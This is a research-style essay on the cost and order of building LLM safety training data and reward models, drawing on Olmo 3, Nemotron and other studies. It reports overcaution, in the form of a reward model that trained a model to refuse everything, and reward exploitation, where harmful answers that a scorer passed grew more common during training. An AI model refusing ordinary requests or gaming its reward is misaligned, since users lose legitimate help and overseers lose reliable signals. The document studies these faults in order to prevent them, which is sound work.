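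Human preference data takes more labor than rules. Annotators rated four answers to each prompt, or more than 23,000 answers for the training prompts alone, and the team reviewed samples of their work every week. Some annotators favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Fixing this kind of problem can mean discarding ratings and collecting new ones, whereas a corrected rule applies to all the data at once. Mu and colleagues were promoting the rules as an alternative to human data, but their account is plausible because they had to repair their own preference data after a failed run.

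An automatic judge can be very cheap. Lee and colleagues paid $1.60 to $2.20 in judge calls for a run with Jev's probability as the reward. Each run produced 76,800 answers, so scoring a thousand cost two or three cents. Training took about six hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. At those rates, the 27-run crossed design would take about a week on one chip and cost around $50 in judge calls. A large developer's costs would be much higher, because these runs used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained only small add-on sets of weights.

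### What a prompt mixture costs

Mu and colleagues used a moderation model to gather about 6,700 safety prompts automatically. A team whose policy covers a topic that no moderation model detects would have to build a classifier first. The researchers also assumed that the people responsible had already agreed which requests were unsafe and how the model should respond. Their example policy refuses requests to produce hateful content but allows requests to classify it. Someone with relevant expertise has to make many such distinctions, and the count of 6,700 prompts doesn't reflect that work.

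A small set of matched harmless prompts takes few model calls to produce. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones, then submitted each of the 248 results to GPT-4o and redid any that it refused. This takes at least two calls per prompt, or about 500 in total. But the procedure relies on GPT-4o to judge borderline cases. If GPT-4o wrongly refuses a harmless request, the procedure replaces it, so the set may lack some of the harmless prompts that are hardest for models to judge.

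A large collection may contain few useful prompts. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team sampled about a million answers with reasoning and about a million without it to find prompts that drew both safe and unsafe answers. Of the roughly 133,000 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, the team kept 13,700 for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it. With a different starting model or scorer, it would have kept a different set.

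Finding out whether a change to the mixture worked may be the most expensive part of making it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training data behind unwanted behavior in OLMo 2, an open model trained on 378,341 preference pairs. Testing each data change meant repeating the whole preference-training stage, so the researchers studied one behavior thoroughly instead of several superficially. By contrast, Lee and colleagues could test a new version of Jev on 4,324 existing answers for 14 cents. Because a team can learn a good deal about a scorer without training anything, there is a strong reason to check the scorer first.

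### Checking the ranking before training

The check needs a set of prompts that the team didn't use to build the reward. For each prompt, the team collects one ideal answer and several flawed ones, then scores them all. The ranking error for prompt type k is

error_k = (comparisons where a flawed answer outscores the ideal one) / (all comparisons that include an ideal answer)

Mu and colleagues used four answers per prompt, which gives three comparisons with the ideal answer. For a harmless prompt, one of the flawed answers might be a needless refusal.

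A team has to measure the grader's error separately for each type of prompt. On prompts that deserved compliance, the error fell from 32.67% with the smallest grader to 1.52% with the largest. On prompts that deserved a firm refusal, it fell from 5.18% to 0.28%. The second-smallest grader had an error of less than 1% on firm refusals, so a team that tested it only on harmful prompts would have thought it nearly perfect. But it got more than one in six comparisons wrong on harmless prompts. An average over all the prompts would be about 8%, which would hide how high the error is on harmless ones.

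A small test set is enough to find serious faults. With 100 prompts of one type and three comparisons each, a scorer with a true error rate of 5% would make about 15 mistakes, give or take four. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish that scorer from one with a 17% error rate, but not to distinguish an error rate of 1.5% from one of 0.5%.

The flawed answers used to test a reward model need to include the mistakes the team worries about. The first human reward model in Mu and colleagues' study scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers, but the researchers discovered this only after reinforcement learning had produced a model that refused everything. Testing on a held-out part of the same preference data might not have revealed the fault, because two thirds of the harmless prompts had no badly rated refusal to compare with a good answer. Adding a needless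 refusal to every harmless test prompt would probably have exposed it before training.

Ties also need to count as errors. A reward that measures only harm gives a helpful answer and a needless refusal the same score, so its error on those comparisons would be zero under the definition above, even though it can train a model to refuse almost everything.

It isn't clear how low the error must be. Lee and colleagues tested their helpfulness question on 300 pairs of answers, and the preferred answer scored higher in only 77% of them, but adding the question to the reward still greatly improved the models' answers to ordinary instructions. Confusing two reasonable answers probably does less damage than scoring a refusal above a helpful answer, so using a single cutoff for every kind of mistake would make little sense.

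Passing the check doesn't guarantee a good result, because training can exploit mistakes that are rare in the test set. Jev and WildGuard were about equally accurate at detecting harm in human-labeled answers, with F1 scores of 0.768 and 0.763. When WildGuard supplied the reward, however, one of two independent graders found that harmful answers WildGuard had passed with high confidence became more common during training. Their share of all answers to harmful prompts rose in both runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one. The other grader found almost no change. With Jev's probability as the reward, the first grader found a decrease in most runs. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a trial training run, monitored by two graders that don't supply the reward, followed by a human audit if the results are unclear.

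### An order of work

These costs suggest the following order:

1. Measure the reward's ranking error on each type of prompt and correct any serious fault.
2. Make sure the mixture includes every type of prompt that matters.
3. Tune the proportions.
4. Refine the scorer.

Checking how the reward ranks answers comes first because more prompts can't make up for a reward that scores the wrong answer higher. Suppose a model refuses too many questions about medicines. Adding more of these questions should help if the reward scores helpful answers above refusals, but it will make the problem worse if the reward scores refusals higher.

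Adding missing types of prompts takes priority over adjusting proportions because leaving out a type can have a very large effect, as the experiments with disguised harmless prompts showed. Types can differ in form as well as topic. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety training in several languages, added short harmless requests beginning with words such as "Write" or "Explain". Without them, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests.

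Tuning the prompt proportions takes several training runs, so it makes sense to first fix any faults that would spoil all of them. In Lee and colleagues' setup, testing five proportions would take about 30 hours on one chip. Refining the grader further comes last because its benefits are less certain. In the same setup, changing the random seed often made as much difference as changing the grader.

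This order is an inference from separate experiments, not something a team has tested against another order.

### What open-model developers did

Published recipes show how developers divided their effort, but they rarely isolate the effect of one safety decision. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so they show what the whole mixture adds. It instead reports results from training a model on five datasets one at a time, but none of them was about safety.

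*Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures. The table shows the data for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model.

| Stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% | For safety prompts, answers from DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% | Answers from a large model preferred to those from a small one |
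| Reinforcement learning | No safety category | 104,869 | Not listed | Correctness checks and a judge of chat quality |

The team reused safety prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3, and tested what each category of data added to a small fine-tuning mixture. Adding safety data raised the average score across nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. The benchmarks covered skills such as math, coding and following instructions, so the result suggests that safety data didn't reduce general ability but provides no evidence about refusals.

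The DPO stage shows why safety prompts in the mixture aren't enough. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This is a reasonable way to teach better reasoning, but the larger model's answer to a harmful request isn't necessarily safer. If the larger model complied and the smaller one refused, the pair would train Olmo to comply. Comparing the two answers to each harmful prompt would show how often this happened.

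*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several examples in Olmo 3's training data that taught compliance with unsafe requests, and it reports worse results on safety tests after DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also found that DPO increased the rate of unsafe answers in both the reasoning and the ordinary chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. But *Olmo 3* reports that the reasoning model's safety score rose slightly after DPO, from 65.8 to 67.7, so the direction depends on the test. The stages also differed in both data and training method, so these comparisons can't show that the preference pairs caused the worse results.

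When the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data, the 32-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The data had no safety category, although some of the general chat prompts may have touched on safety. Much of the model's overall safety gain therefore came from longer training on other tasks rather than from the safety prompts used earlier.

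NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes work on both prompts and rewards. NVIDIA mixed unsafe requests and common jailbreaks with safe prompts, added instructions to elicit suitable refusals, and filtered the answers with a safety classifier. It also trained a 235-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and synthetic safety data. To save compute, it had the reward model compare only 16 of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 answers to each prompt.

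The NVIDIA team decided how much of each fine-tuning dataset to include based on roughly how much of it was needed when it was used alone. This takes less work than testing many complete mixtures, but it can miss cases where one dataset changes the effect of another. The main results cover knowledge, reasoning, tool use and chat but not safety or over-refusal, so we can't tell from them whether the safety recipe worked.

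### Objections to the order

A team can't measure ranking error until it has decided which answers are ideal, which suggests that it should write a response policy before doing anything else. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an explicit response policy as its main advance over Nano's approach. Under this policy, the model should offer resources such as a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer the harmless part and ignore the rest, depending on the request. A model couldn't learn these distinctions from a reward that scores every safe answer the same.

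But a written policy doesn't settle every case. Lee and colleagues' two annotators worked from the same guidelines, yet their agreement on which answers were harmful was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample contained many difficult answers, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. A team could write a short policy, have several people label a few dozen borderline prompts, and clarify the policy where they disagree. This would take little work compared with relabeling thousands of prompts later.

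The team also needs examples of each prompt type before it can check the ranking, so the first two steps overlap. But the initial collection can be small, because Mu and colleagues fit the weights of their reward with about 300 prompts per category.

More seriously, refining the scorer can undo the tuning of the prompt proportions. In the toy case with 20% harmful prompts, strengthening a weak reward for compliance (from b = 0.25 to b = 1) cuts refusals from 50% to 23%, so the team would have to retune the proportions. GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, but not one that alters which answers score higher.

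This is a good reason to finish the scorer before tuning the proportions, especially when training is expensive. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 15 days at first and 6 days after the team improved its software. At the faster speed, testing five proportions one after another would still take a month, and each later change to the scorer could add another month. The Olmo team said that the cost of such experiments kept it from testing the full range of datasets and algorithms.

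Tuning on a smaller model would take less computing power, but the best proportions may not be the same for a larger one. The Olmo team used its 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model because it lacked the time and computing power to develop another. A team with the same limits could tune the proportions on the small model, then use one or two runs of the large model to check that refusals haven't shifted. A team whose runs take only six hours has time to tune the proportions roughly at first and again after it finishes the scorer.
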